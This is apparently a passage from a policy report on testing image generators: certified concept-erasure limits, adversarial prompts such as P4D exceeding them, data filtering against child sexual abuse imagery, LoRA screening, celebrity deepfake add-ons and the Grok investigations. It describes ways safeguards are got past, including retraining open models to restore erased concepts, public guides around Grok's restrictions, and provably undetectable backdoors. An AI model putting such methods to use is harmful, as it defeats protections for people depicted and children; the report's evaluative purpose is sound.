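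Other limits are lower than the formula seems to allow. The average limit for UCE across ten artistic styles was 5.1%, but the accuracies reported for the two SD-Turbo classifiers imply a minimum of 16.7%. The margins add 4 points, and the classifiers' error rates add another 12.7, based on accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1%. Either the classifiers were far more accurate on those styles, or the researchers calculated the limit differently. A regulator who receives such a certificate should ask for the value of each term in the formula.

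### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate limits the average leakage rate over random points in the neighbourhood. If 1% of the neighbourhood always produced the concept and the rest never did, the average would be 1%, but an attacker who found a point in that 1% would succeed every time.

The number of trials also overstates how varied the test was. In the main experiments, the 138,156 text trials came from only 600 prompts per concept, each steered about 230 times. Mansi and colleagues argue that Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws, not different prompts. That is correct for conclusions about those 600 prompts, but for other prompts on the same subject the effective sample may be as small as 600, which would widen the margin from 0.5 to 7.6 points.

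Attackers can also use prompts outside the neighbourhood. In four of the 36 combinations of model, erasure method and type of concept, at least one attack's success rate exceeded the certified limit. Against styles erased from SD-Turbo with MACE, for example, the attack P4D succeeded 50.2% of the time, above the limit of 42.7%. Mansi and colleagues attribute such cases to prompts made of word fragments with no clear meaning. They consider these prompts unrealistic, but any user can paste one in once somebody has published it.

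The certificate covers only what enters through the text embedding, so it does not rule out a user bringing back a seemingly erased concept by starting from a half-finished picture or training the model further. Certification takes 25 minutes per concept on one graphics processor, compared with 40 and 114 minutes for the two adaptive attacks.

### Why thorough removal damages related concepts

A certificate describes one finished edit, but *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that applies to any edit, however a developer makes it.

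They define a concept by the activations it produces. For every prompt that makes the unedited model draw a horse, they take the average output of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step. These points, with a small margin around each, form the horse's region, $R_u$. Prompts for donkeys and mares have regions of their own, which partly overlap it. The entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

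$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\ne u}R_c\big)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

Suppose that after an edit no prompt produces a horse with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and that the edit moves the activations for other concepts by less than $\gamma$ on average. Under the theorem,

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

where $L$ is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit.

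A prompt in the horse's region produced a horse before the edit and now does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the edit must have moved its activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Donkey prompts in the shared part of the region must move too. If a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts lies there, those concepts move on average by at least $\kappa$ times that distance. Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at 0.174, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$ the horse prompts must move by at least 5.5 units. The estimated $\kappa$ is 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles, so other concepts must move on average by at least 4.4 units for the horse edit and 1.5 for the castle edit. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no edit can achieve both $\varepsilon=0$ and $\gamma=0$.

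The proof assumes that $L$ is finite, that a successful edit moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum amount, and that nearby activations move too. Wang and colleagues support the first two assumptions with measurements on hundreds of pairs of prompts and six erasure methods. A further assumption, stated only in the full proof, is harder to accept. It requires at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts to fall in the overlap, even though $\kappa$ is the share of the horse's region that the overlap covers. Mares and ponies may cover 81% of the horse's region while prompts for teapots and volcanoes fall nowhere near it. The limit is therefore plausible for close relatives of the erased concept, but probably much too high as an average over all the concepts a model can draw.

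Moving an activation also may not spoil the picture, since the model may still draw a good donkey. The evidence of damage comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues applied 13 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles one at a time. They tested direct requests and indirect prompts, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack that never mentions a horse. The table shows average results for four of the methods. The last two columns compare how often a classifier recognised other concepts before and after the edit.

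| Model | Erased concept appears on direct request (%) | Erased concept appears with indirect prompt (%) | Related concepts preserved (%) | Unrelated concepts preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UCE | 19.4 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 0.6 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

None of the 13 methods both preserved more than 80% of related concepts and kept the erased concept out of more than 90% of pictures when it was requested directly. STEREO damaged related concepts more as entanglement increased. It preserved 32% of them after erasing castles but only 1.8% after erasing dogs, which had the highest estimated $\kappa$, 0.89.

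The erased concept returned about as rarely with RECE as with STEREO, but RECE preserved three times as much of the related concepts. Much of STEREO's damage must come from its design, and the experiments do not show how much damage is unavoidable. Estimates of $\kappa$ also depend on the denoising step and the model. For castles, $\kappa$ was 0.27 at the middle denoising step, 0.77 at an earlier step, and 0.72 in SDXL. The ranking of concepts by $\kappa$ was more stable within Stable Diffusion 1.4, so $\kappa$ may help predict which concepts will be hard to erase cleanly in a given model.

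The theorem's experiments covered only objects. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) reports a similar overlap in the text encoder for harmful content. A classifier trained to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary ones recognised 94.5% of unsafe phrases it had not seen before. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary phrases, but 27% of harmless phrases on neighbouring subjects such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflicts. The unsafe phrases also varied along many directions, about 22 for a typical category and 187 for all seven categories together. Removing more of these directions distorted more of the harmless phrases. Like other findings about the text encoder, these are only weak evidence of what the denoiser can draw.

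*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats erasure as reducing the mutual information between a concept and the pictures, which is zero when the pictures reveal nothing about the concept. The paper also lists the loss of related, harmless content as a risk of aggressive edits.

### Which limits matter to a regulator

In testing ordinary use, checking the pictures is harder than generating them. At one picture per second, a single graphics processor could make three million pictures in 35 days. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, people have to review about 30,000 of them, and they will not see the prohibited pictures that the detector missed. Choosing the prompts is also difficult, because a guarantee based on last year's requests may not hold after users learn new wording. A regulator could specify the population of requests, the highest acceptable failure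 rate and the confidence level, and require a new test when usage changes.

No sample of ordinary requests can provide the same guarantee against attackers. A regulator can instead require searches of a fixed length with white-box access, and ask for the success rate at several points during the searches. This would reveal any rise like the one against UCE.

Inspection has a theoretical limit when the provider is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can give a classifier hidden behaviour that no efficient input-output test will find. For certain simple training algorithms, it proves that even efficient inspection of the weights and training data will fail to find such behaviour.

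Entanglement matters most when a provider promises to remove a concept completely with no side effects, which the EU ban does not require. If a provider relies on erasure, the regulator should ask for test results on closely related lawful subjects, such as medical pictures when the erased concept is nudity. Tests on unrelated subjects could miss the damage. AdvUnlearn, for example, preserved 99.4% of unrelated concepts but only 71.5% of related ones.

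## Indirect tests: child sexual abuse imagery

Most of the tests described so far end with someone checking whether a generated image shows the prohibited content. Generating child sexual abuse imagery is generally a crime, even for the company that built the model, so an inspector has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's internal representations, its behaviour with harmless substitutes, and its training data.

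### The legal bar on testing

According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, published in November 2025, companies that want to test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse imagery are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". They therefore can't tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked.

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover investigating whether somebody made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, which bears on the UK offence, and testing whether a tool could be used to create such material. Section 112's list of offences includes making intimate images of adults without their consent, so the scheme could also cover tests for adult deepfakes.

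Section 111 protects a tester only after Parliament has approved the regulations and the tester has received an authorisation, which may come with conditions and fees. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to get abuse images removed from the internet, as possible testers. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May before the power took effect, names no authorised body.

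The section permits testing but does not require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory. A provider that never applies for authorisation will have no direct test results for a regulator to examine.

Recital 13 of the European Union's regulation allows for evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), but only where national law offers a "without right" defence, which treats the act as lawful in the circumstances. The recital doesn't create that defence, and under recital 15 the new bans do not prevent prosecution under other laws, so a tester has to check the criminal law of the member state concerned.

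Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate child sexual abuse imagery is unlawful in the United States, whatever the person's intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds. A test may therefore be unlawful even if the model is stopped before its decoder produces a visible picture. Researchers have used harmless substitutes to study models without attempting such generation. Suriyakumar and colleagues also examined models trained on abuse images, gaining access to the models through authorised organisations.

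A test that generates no images can still raise a legal problem once the UK offence is in force, because the inspector may need to possess an adapted model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires anyone who relies on the defence for criminal investigations to prove that purpose, so an authorisation under section 111 could give an inspector a clearer legal position.

### Why clean training data is not enough

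It is difficult for a provider to guarantee that a training dataset with billions of pictures contains no abuse images. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 abuse images through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that Stable Diffusion's developers had used. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's makers had screened it for illegal content with keywords and hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, so a search by hash finds only images that somebody has already identified.

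Even perfectly clean training data would not show that the model lacks the capability. The US definition of the material requires both a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a model may learn about each from lawful pictures. Training favors reusable representations of objects and their properties. A model trained on pictures of red cars and blue bicycles can often draw a red bicycle, because the weights that respond to "red" also work with "bicycle". The network doesn't need a dedicated feature for the combination, as the earlier glass bicycle example showed.

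*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, cites research in which image generators needed a critical number of training examples before they could combine concepts. A model that has learned both concepts may therefore still fail to combine them.

A developer who wants to use filtering to stop a model from combining children with sexual content has to remove at least one of the two from the training data. The child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children would work.

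### The data-filtering experiment

The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the prohibited picture. The filter removed children from the training data but left glasses in, just as a real filter might remove children and leave adult sexual content.

The researchers first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children. On a test set of about 10,000 pictures of people, the most sensitive detector found 93.9% of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35.0% of those without. They used it to filter two public datasets, CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million), removing just over a quarter of each. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

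For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on all the pictures and another on the filtered set. Both models used the design of the first Stable Diffusion models, with the same settings, starting weights and order of data. The researchers trained only the denoiser from scratch. They took the text encoder from an existing model, so the filter did not affect what the encoder had learned about words for children.

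Human raters then judged whether pictures from each model showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers used the share that did to calculate $Q$, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of producing at least one such picture.

For the filtered models, $Q$ was 12 with CC3M and 9 with LAION-Face. It fell to 9 and 7, respectively, when software refined the requests. A $Q$ of 12 attempts means the filtered CC3M model still produced the stand-in in about 23% of its pictures.

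Filtering made raters much less confident that the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. The children they did see in the filtered models' pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight in the unfiltered models' pictures. Filtering also affected lawful subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model had more difficulty drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women looked more like paintings.

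Creţu and colleagues also suggest how a developer could define adequate protection:

$$t_1+t_2Q\ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and judge one picture, and $t_{\max}$ is how long the developer wants the model to hold out. The paper's example is 20 years. If an attempt takes a minute and the attacker doesn't adapt the model, $Q$ would have to be about 10.5 million. To demonstrate this by sampling, with 95% confidence, a tester would also need about 10.5 million pictures without a failure.

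### Closed and open models

The provider of a closed model controls its weights, so most users can only send requests. For these models, Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection. They tested it alone, but a real service would also filter requests and finished pictures. Needing a few extra attempts may matter more if the provider suspends users who keep trying.

For open models, they conclude that filtering offers no protection, because users can train them further. After such training on lawful pictures, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed only one more.

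A better detector would not solve this problem. To imitate perfect filtering, the researchers chose Sprigatito, a cartoon character released after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model could not draw the character from its name or from 20 descriptions, each tried five times. After further training on pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. A provider's claim that an open model can't produce something may therefore be true at release but become false once somebody retrains a copy.

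The figure of 12 attempts is not an estimate for abuse imagery. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and may be easier for a model to combine with a child than something that changes the whole picture. The test pictures also showed mostly faces and little of the body. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm that the stand-in behaves like abuse imagery. They expect filtering to work less well for models trained on billions of pictures, since the filter would miss more pictures of children, but they did not train models on that many.

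More drastic filtering can make a model worse at ordinary requests. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier project whose developers removed every picture of a person from the training data and then could not get the model to draw people. Few providers of general image generators would accept that limitation.

### What inspection could add

An inspector could fit one probe for apparent age, using lawful pictures of clothed people, and another for nudity, using lawful pictures of adults. Both probes would probably succeed in a general model, but this would provide little evidence about the prohibited combination because both abilities have lawful uses. A failure to detect either age or nudity would be more informative, provided that the inspector had measured how often the probe misses concepts deliberately added to other models.

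Ordinary output tests can often answer the same question. If a provider says that filtering has left its model unable to draw children, a lawful picture from the model of a child at a playground would refute the claim. Probes are more useful when the model has learned to refuse requests for pictures of children or an output filter blocks them, since the network may still represent children internally.

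Testing whether a model can combine the parts is harder. An inspector could take 200 harmless pairs, such as a child with glasses or an adult in armour, and record how strongly the network represents each part and how much the two representations overlap. The inspector would then use pairs left out of the analysis to check whether these measurements predict which pairs the model draws well. If they do, the inspector could measure the parts of the prohibited combination separately and estimate how well the model would combine them, without prompting it for both together.

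This estimate of the model's capability could be too high if the provider trained the model to avoid that exact combination, or too low if abuse images slipped into the training data. According to Kale and colleagues, auditing this capability with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, is unexplored. *Position* (2026), a related paper, adds that researchers who seek out models trained on abuse images to test such methods may put themselves at risk.

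### Screening add-ons without making pictures

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower task of detecting whether somebody has trained a model specifically on prohibited material. People often adapt image generators with LoRAs, small files of weight changes that can be shared separately from the model. An inspector with both the original model and the LoRA can examine what the LoRA changes.

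Suriyakumar and colleagues run the adapted model on random noise without a prompt and record the activations in one or more layers. In its simplest form, their measure is

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

where $\Delta$ is the add-on, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ samples of noise, and $H^{(t)}$ is the set of activations at step $t$ out of $T$. The average shows how the add-on shifts the network's activity in general. A classifier then learns which shifts go with which kind of training data, and nobody decodes a picture.

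To develop the method, called Gaussian probing, the researchers trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings so that the classifier could not rely on them. They used 1,024 samples of noise for each add-on. They tested the method on add-ons from public platforms and on real add-ons trained on abuse images, and report that it reliably detected both kinds of harmful specialisation. A simpler classifier that used the raw weights sometimes scored higher on datasets it had not seen, but the researchers found it was partly recognising the style of particular datasets instead of their content.

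The test doesn't show what the original model could already do. It also checks only for add-ons trained directly on prohibited material, so it could miss the same ability acquired another way.

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, avoid running the model at all. Their method is easiest to follow with an idealised add-on whose weight change is

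$$\Delta W=\gamma\,wa^{T},\qquad \Delta Wx=\gamma\,(a^{T}x)\,w$$

The vector $a$ determines which inputs $x$ trigger the change, $w$ is the direction that the change adds to the network's activations, and $\gamma$ is its strength. For example, if $a=(1,0)$, $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\gamma=2$, the input $(3,1)$ adds $(3.6,4.8)$. Doubling $\gamma$ doubles both numbers but doesn't change the direction. Real add-ons are more complicated, so the researchers calculate the direction of the strongest change in each layer and give these directions to a classifier.

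The researchers used apparent age as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse imagery and trained 300 add-ons on faces of children, youths or adults. The classifier's average score was 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.976 for telling apart seven general subjects, such as faces, birds and textures, and 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The classifier could not identify the training settings from the same directions, which suggests it was responding to the subject.

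An illustrator of school books might train an add-on on children's faces, so finding such an add-on is not evidence of abuse. A screen that scores well can also produce many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 uploaded files are harmful, and a screen catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 1,000 harmless files. Reviewers could not sort the flagged files by generating images from them, so they would need training records, account information or help from an authorised tester.

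### Checking a provider's filtering

A provider that claims to have removed every picture of a child should be able to give an inspector access to the filtered dataset. If people checked 10,000 pictures drawn at random and found no children, the rule of three would put the share of pictures that show children at no more than 0.03%, with 95% confidence. In a dataset of two billion pictures, that still allows for up to 600,000 pictures of children.

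An inspector could roughly cross-check the filter by probing the model's internal representations. If the model represents young children's faces in detail, the filter probably missed many pictures. The model might also have learned about children from paintings or dolls, so the inspector should ask whether the filter covered those too. The filtered models in Creţu and colleagues' experiment generated older-looking children, and a probe for apparent age might detect a similar shift in a commercial model.

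Probes can't rule out abuse images in the dataset, but an organisation with legal access to hashes of known abuse images can search the dataset for them. Kale and colleagues call for ways to recover training data from a model without prompting it for abuse images, since using existing techniques would break US law.

### The AISI and Thorn protocol

On 17 December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol that it had written with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Narayan (2026), a minister, gave its title as *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention* in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a question in Parliament. CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

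The protocol is guidance for developers and for platforms that host models. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that the protocol covers safe design, monitoring, access controls and responses to misuse. Its list of unsolved technical problems includes reliably detecting abuse material in training data and in models' outputs. Both matter for indirect tests, because a provider can't prove that its data is clean with a detector that misses images, and a low failure rate means little if the detector can't recognise failures.

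Kale and colleagues, at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, published a separate list of 15 open problems. Several concern the evidence an inspector would want, including how much protection partial data cleaning gives, how to stop models combining risky concepts, and how to assess models automatically. They also consider current erasure methods inadequate for this purpose because they offer only probabilistic guarantees. They call for audits that need no images, both because of the law and because abuse imagery can traumatise the people who review it.

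### What would still need authorised testing

A provider that relies on its safeguards under the EU ban has to show that they work. Probes and stand-ins can't show how often a complete service fails, because the service may handle a harmless request, such as one for a child wearing glasses, quite differently from a prohibited one. To measure the failure rate, a tester would have to send prohibited requests to the service and record what gets through, which requires legal authority.

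Authorised testers could also test 20 models both directly and with harmless stand-ins, then publish how well the stand-in results predicted the direct ones, without releasing the requests or the pictures. If the predictions were accurate, a regulator without authorisation could use stand-ins to screen new models and refer doubtful cases for direct testing. Testers would need to repeat the comparison as providers adopted new safeguards, especially ones aimed only at the prohibited combination.

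Even after a model passes an authorised test, offenders will keep trying to misuse it, particularly if it is an open model that they can run on their own computers. AISI therefore warns that checks on base models before release can't fully prevent misuse.

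## Observation of services in use: deepfakes of real people

To make a sexual deepfake of an adult, a generator combines a body, which it can draw from general knowledge, with the likeness of one identifiable person. An inspector can find that likeness inside the model only if the model has learned it. The model needs to have learned it if the user supplies only a name, but not if the user supplies a photograph.

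### A name or a photograph

If an image generator produces a film star's face when a user types the star's name, the model must have learned to connect the two, so its weights contain information about the face that an inspector could look for. Tian and colleagues found features for particular celebrities in a text encoder, and Suriyakumar and colleagues showed that celebrities' faces erased from a model can return after it is trained on pictures of other people.

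A probe for a named person needs an extra control, a second probe fitted to an invented name. Suppose an inspector fits a probe that separates prompts about a singer from other prompts. The text vectors carry the singer's name into the denoiser, so the probe could succeed by detecting the name even if the model had never learned the face. If the probe for the invented name works equally well, neither probe is evidence of a stored likeness. A simpler test is to generate clothed portraits from the singer's name and compare them with photographs of the singer using face-recognition software. Internal tests become useful when a filter blocks the name or the provider says it has erased the person from the model.

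A model may also link a person's face to words other than their name. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of image generators that people share online, counted a model as depicting an actor even if its title named only a character, such as "Walter White" for Bryan Cranston. An inspector who searched only for the actor's name could miss a face linked to the character's name.

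A model can change the clothes in an uploaded photograph without having learned who the person is. Some editors add noise to the photograph and have the model finish it, and others feed it into the network alongside the prompt, so that attention layers can copy details of the face. In both cases, the face is present in the activations during the run, but the weights do not change. An inspector who searched the weights for a victim could therefore find no trace of her, even if the model had produced thousands of deepfakes of her.

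The inspector can still test the editing ability, for example by asking the model to replace a jacket with a raincoat in photographs of consenting adults and measuring how closely the face in each new picture matches the original. A close match would show that the model can change a person's clothes while keeping them recognisable. Lawful try-on tools can do this too, so the inspector would also need to know whether the model can draw nudity and what the service does when a user asks for a nude picture of a real person. Testing that request directly needs the consent of the person shown. The UK regulator Ofcom (2026) explains that since 6 February 2026 it has been unlawful to create an intimate image of somebody without consent, or to ask for one.

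Inspectors have even less to find when a deceptive picture is not sexual. A fake photograph of a minister accepting an envelope of cash only has to show a face, two hands and an envelope. Whether it deceives anyone depends on the caption and on whether the meeting took place.

### Add-ons that carry a likeness

Users of open models can also download add-on weights that somebody has already trained on pictures of the person. Hawkins and colleagues measured how common these were on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites that host models. They used the sites' descriptions and statistics and, for ethical reasons, generated no pictures.

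By December 2024, Civitai had 34,439 model variants that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". They had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were tagged as LoRAs. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one a man, and two mixed groups. Creators used "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 variants had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

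The researchers then took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX from both sites, leaving out those with few downloads, and sorted them by hand using their names and descriptions. They judged that 810 of the 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants (7%) and 1,271 of the 4,358 FLUX variants (29%) were meant to depict identifiable people. About 96% of these depicted women. FLUX came out in August 2024, and by December, 44.3% of new FLUX LoRAs on Civitai were for deepfakes.

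The number of variants meant for sexual pictures is harder to determine. Among the "Celebrity" variants, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude". Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people on its pages at the time, so creators had a reason to leave out explicit words, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some hid the intended use. The downloads also don't show how many pictures people made, or of what kind.

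Inspecting the files could partly fill that gap. The Gaussian probing method from the previous section detected add-ons trained on adult pornography without generating a picture, so a hosting site could use a similar method to flag celebrity add-ons trained on nude photographs. That method would miss an add-on trained only on clothed portraits, which a user could combine with a base model that can generate nude images.

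A LoRA leaves the base model's file untouched. For each matrix it changes, the computer calculates

$$W=W_0+BA$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, which training leaves fixed, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that hold everything new. If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, they contain 32,000 numbers together. Two people can therefore have identical copies of a base model, one for drawing landscapes and the other for making deepfakes of a colleague.

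According to the descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 20 photographs, a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes can be enough to train such an add-on. Even if an inspector correctly finds that a base model has no likeness of a private person, that doesn't rule out deepfakes of her, because anyone with 20 pictures of her can add the likeness afterwards.

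### The Grok investigations

Most of what regulators have learned about deepfakes from large commercial services concerns Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could have the chatbot alter photographs of real people by typing a few words. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes sexualised pictures made from ordinary photos people had posted online. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Because users supplied the photographs, Grok could make deepfakes of people whose faces it had never learned.

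Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and set a deadline of 9 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, which apply to X as a platform. X had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it.

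Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, Ofcom also announced an audit for February and March in which its researchers would use X and Grok through Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. They would observe the service from outside, much as an ordinary user would. Ofcom did not mention any examination of Grok's weights or activations in its February and October updates on the case.

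Ofcom's powers also depend on how a picture reaches people. The Online Safety Act covers pictures that users can share with each other and requires age checks for pornography, but it generally does not cover what a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom therefore said on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The same weights could produce the same picture on X and in the standalone service, but the illegal-content duties would apply only to the picture on X.

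The remit of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, comes closer to covering the model itself. On 3 February, the ICO opened investigations into X and xAI, the company that developed Grok (ICO, 2026). It said it would analyse "technical design choices" and the safeguards applied to the Grok model, and assess how the tool had used people's personal data to generate sexualised pictures. Inspecting the network might help with this, but design documents and records of the safeguards would probably help more, since the personal data in an uploaded photograph was never in the weights.

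On 26 January, the European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding them. The second point depends on whether a document exists. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

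X changed the service within days. By 15 January it had told Ofcom that it had measures in place to prevent people from using the Grok account to create intimate images. Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe* reports that X promised to "geoblock" pictures of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in countries where they were illegal. A geoblock checks where the user is and requires no change to the model, which may still be able to generate the same images as before.

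In June, Wired found that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok.com despite the restrictions. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of the pictures may have dated from before January, so they are better evidence that the company failed to remove deepfakes than that it failed to stop new ones.

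On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without a verified age could reach some pornography on X under specific conditions, and X had fixed the fault. Ofcom made no finding on the child-protection duties it set aside. It had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which precedes a final decision and a possible fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission's case was also still open on 3 December, and the ICO had announced no outcome. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaching transparency rules, as the law firm RPC notes in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

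Courts may examine the product's design sooner. On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies, including SpaceX (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). They argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*). The lawsuits also allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). In the UK, a High Court claim by the MP Jess Asato tests whether xAI is liable for sexualised pictures that its users generate (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*).

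Finding a feature for nudity in Grok's weights would do little to prove the allegation about the mode, because many general models can draw nudity. Comparing the modes could be more useful. If Grok used the same weights in both and only a filter or an instruction differed, the states could argue that the company had a working safeguard and chose to switch it off. If the weights differed, the training records for that mode's weights would show what the company had tried to teach the model.

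### Where the model and the service differ

A hosted service can be much safer than the model inside it, or more dangerous. Let $g$ be the probability that a prohibited request gets past the prompt filter, $m$ the probability that the model then draws the prohibited picture, and $h$ the probability that the output filter misses it. The user receives the picture with probability

$$P=g\,m\,h$$

Suppose the prompt filter lets through 5% of prohibited requests, the model draws the requested image 90% of the time ($m=0.9$), and the output filter misses 2% of those images. The probability that a prohibited request produces an image that reaches the user is then $P=0.05\times0.9\times0.02=0.0009$, or nine in 10,000. With both filters off, $P$ is 90%. An inspector who examined only the model could at best estimate $m$, and would have to measure it on requests that got past the prompt filter. Those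 requests tend to use indirect wording, which the model may handle differently from a plain request.

An estimate of $m$ is still useful. If $m$ is close to zero, a broken filter does little harm, but if it is 0.9, protection depends almost entirely on the filters, and an authority applying the EU's test of adequate safeguards would know to concentrate on them.

An add-on can raise $m$ without changing the base model. If a website loads a LoRA for nudity whenever a user uploads a photograph, a clean report on the base model doesn't cover the combined model that the website runs on those photographs. The operator could also load the LoRA only for some users.

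An update can prevent a regulator from observing the behaviour it is investigating, even when nobody means to mislead. X announced its new measures within three days of the opening of Ofcom's investigation, and the behavioural audit took place in February and March, so Ofcom could observe only the changed service through its test accounts. To find out how Grok behaved in early January, a regulator needs request logs and saved copies of the filters and weights from that time. A provider can also replace the weights without changing the product's name, so regulators need to record the date and version with any finding about a model.

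Test results also depend on the tester's location and the product tested. A tester in London would see the effect of a geoblock that a tester elsewhere might not see. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants, and a result from one may not hold for the others.

### When the weights are public

The objection that inspectors are looking at the wrong thing is much weaker when the developer has published the weights. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people can run an open model without any filter. In that case, the model is the only part of the developer's product left to inspect.

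It would be useful to know how easily such a model learns a new face. An inspector could train a LoRA for 15 minutes on 20 photographs of a consenting adult, then use face-recognition software to check whether the clothed portraits it generates match that person. Repeating this with longer training would show how much effort it takes to add a person. The thousands of variants on Civitai suggest that it takes very little with Stable Diffusion and FLUX. If a new open model couldn't reproduce the face after an hour of training but could after a day, its developer could claim that deepfakes take longer to produce with it, but not that it can't produce them.

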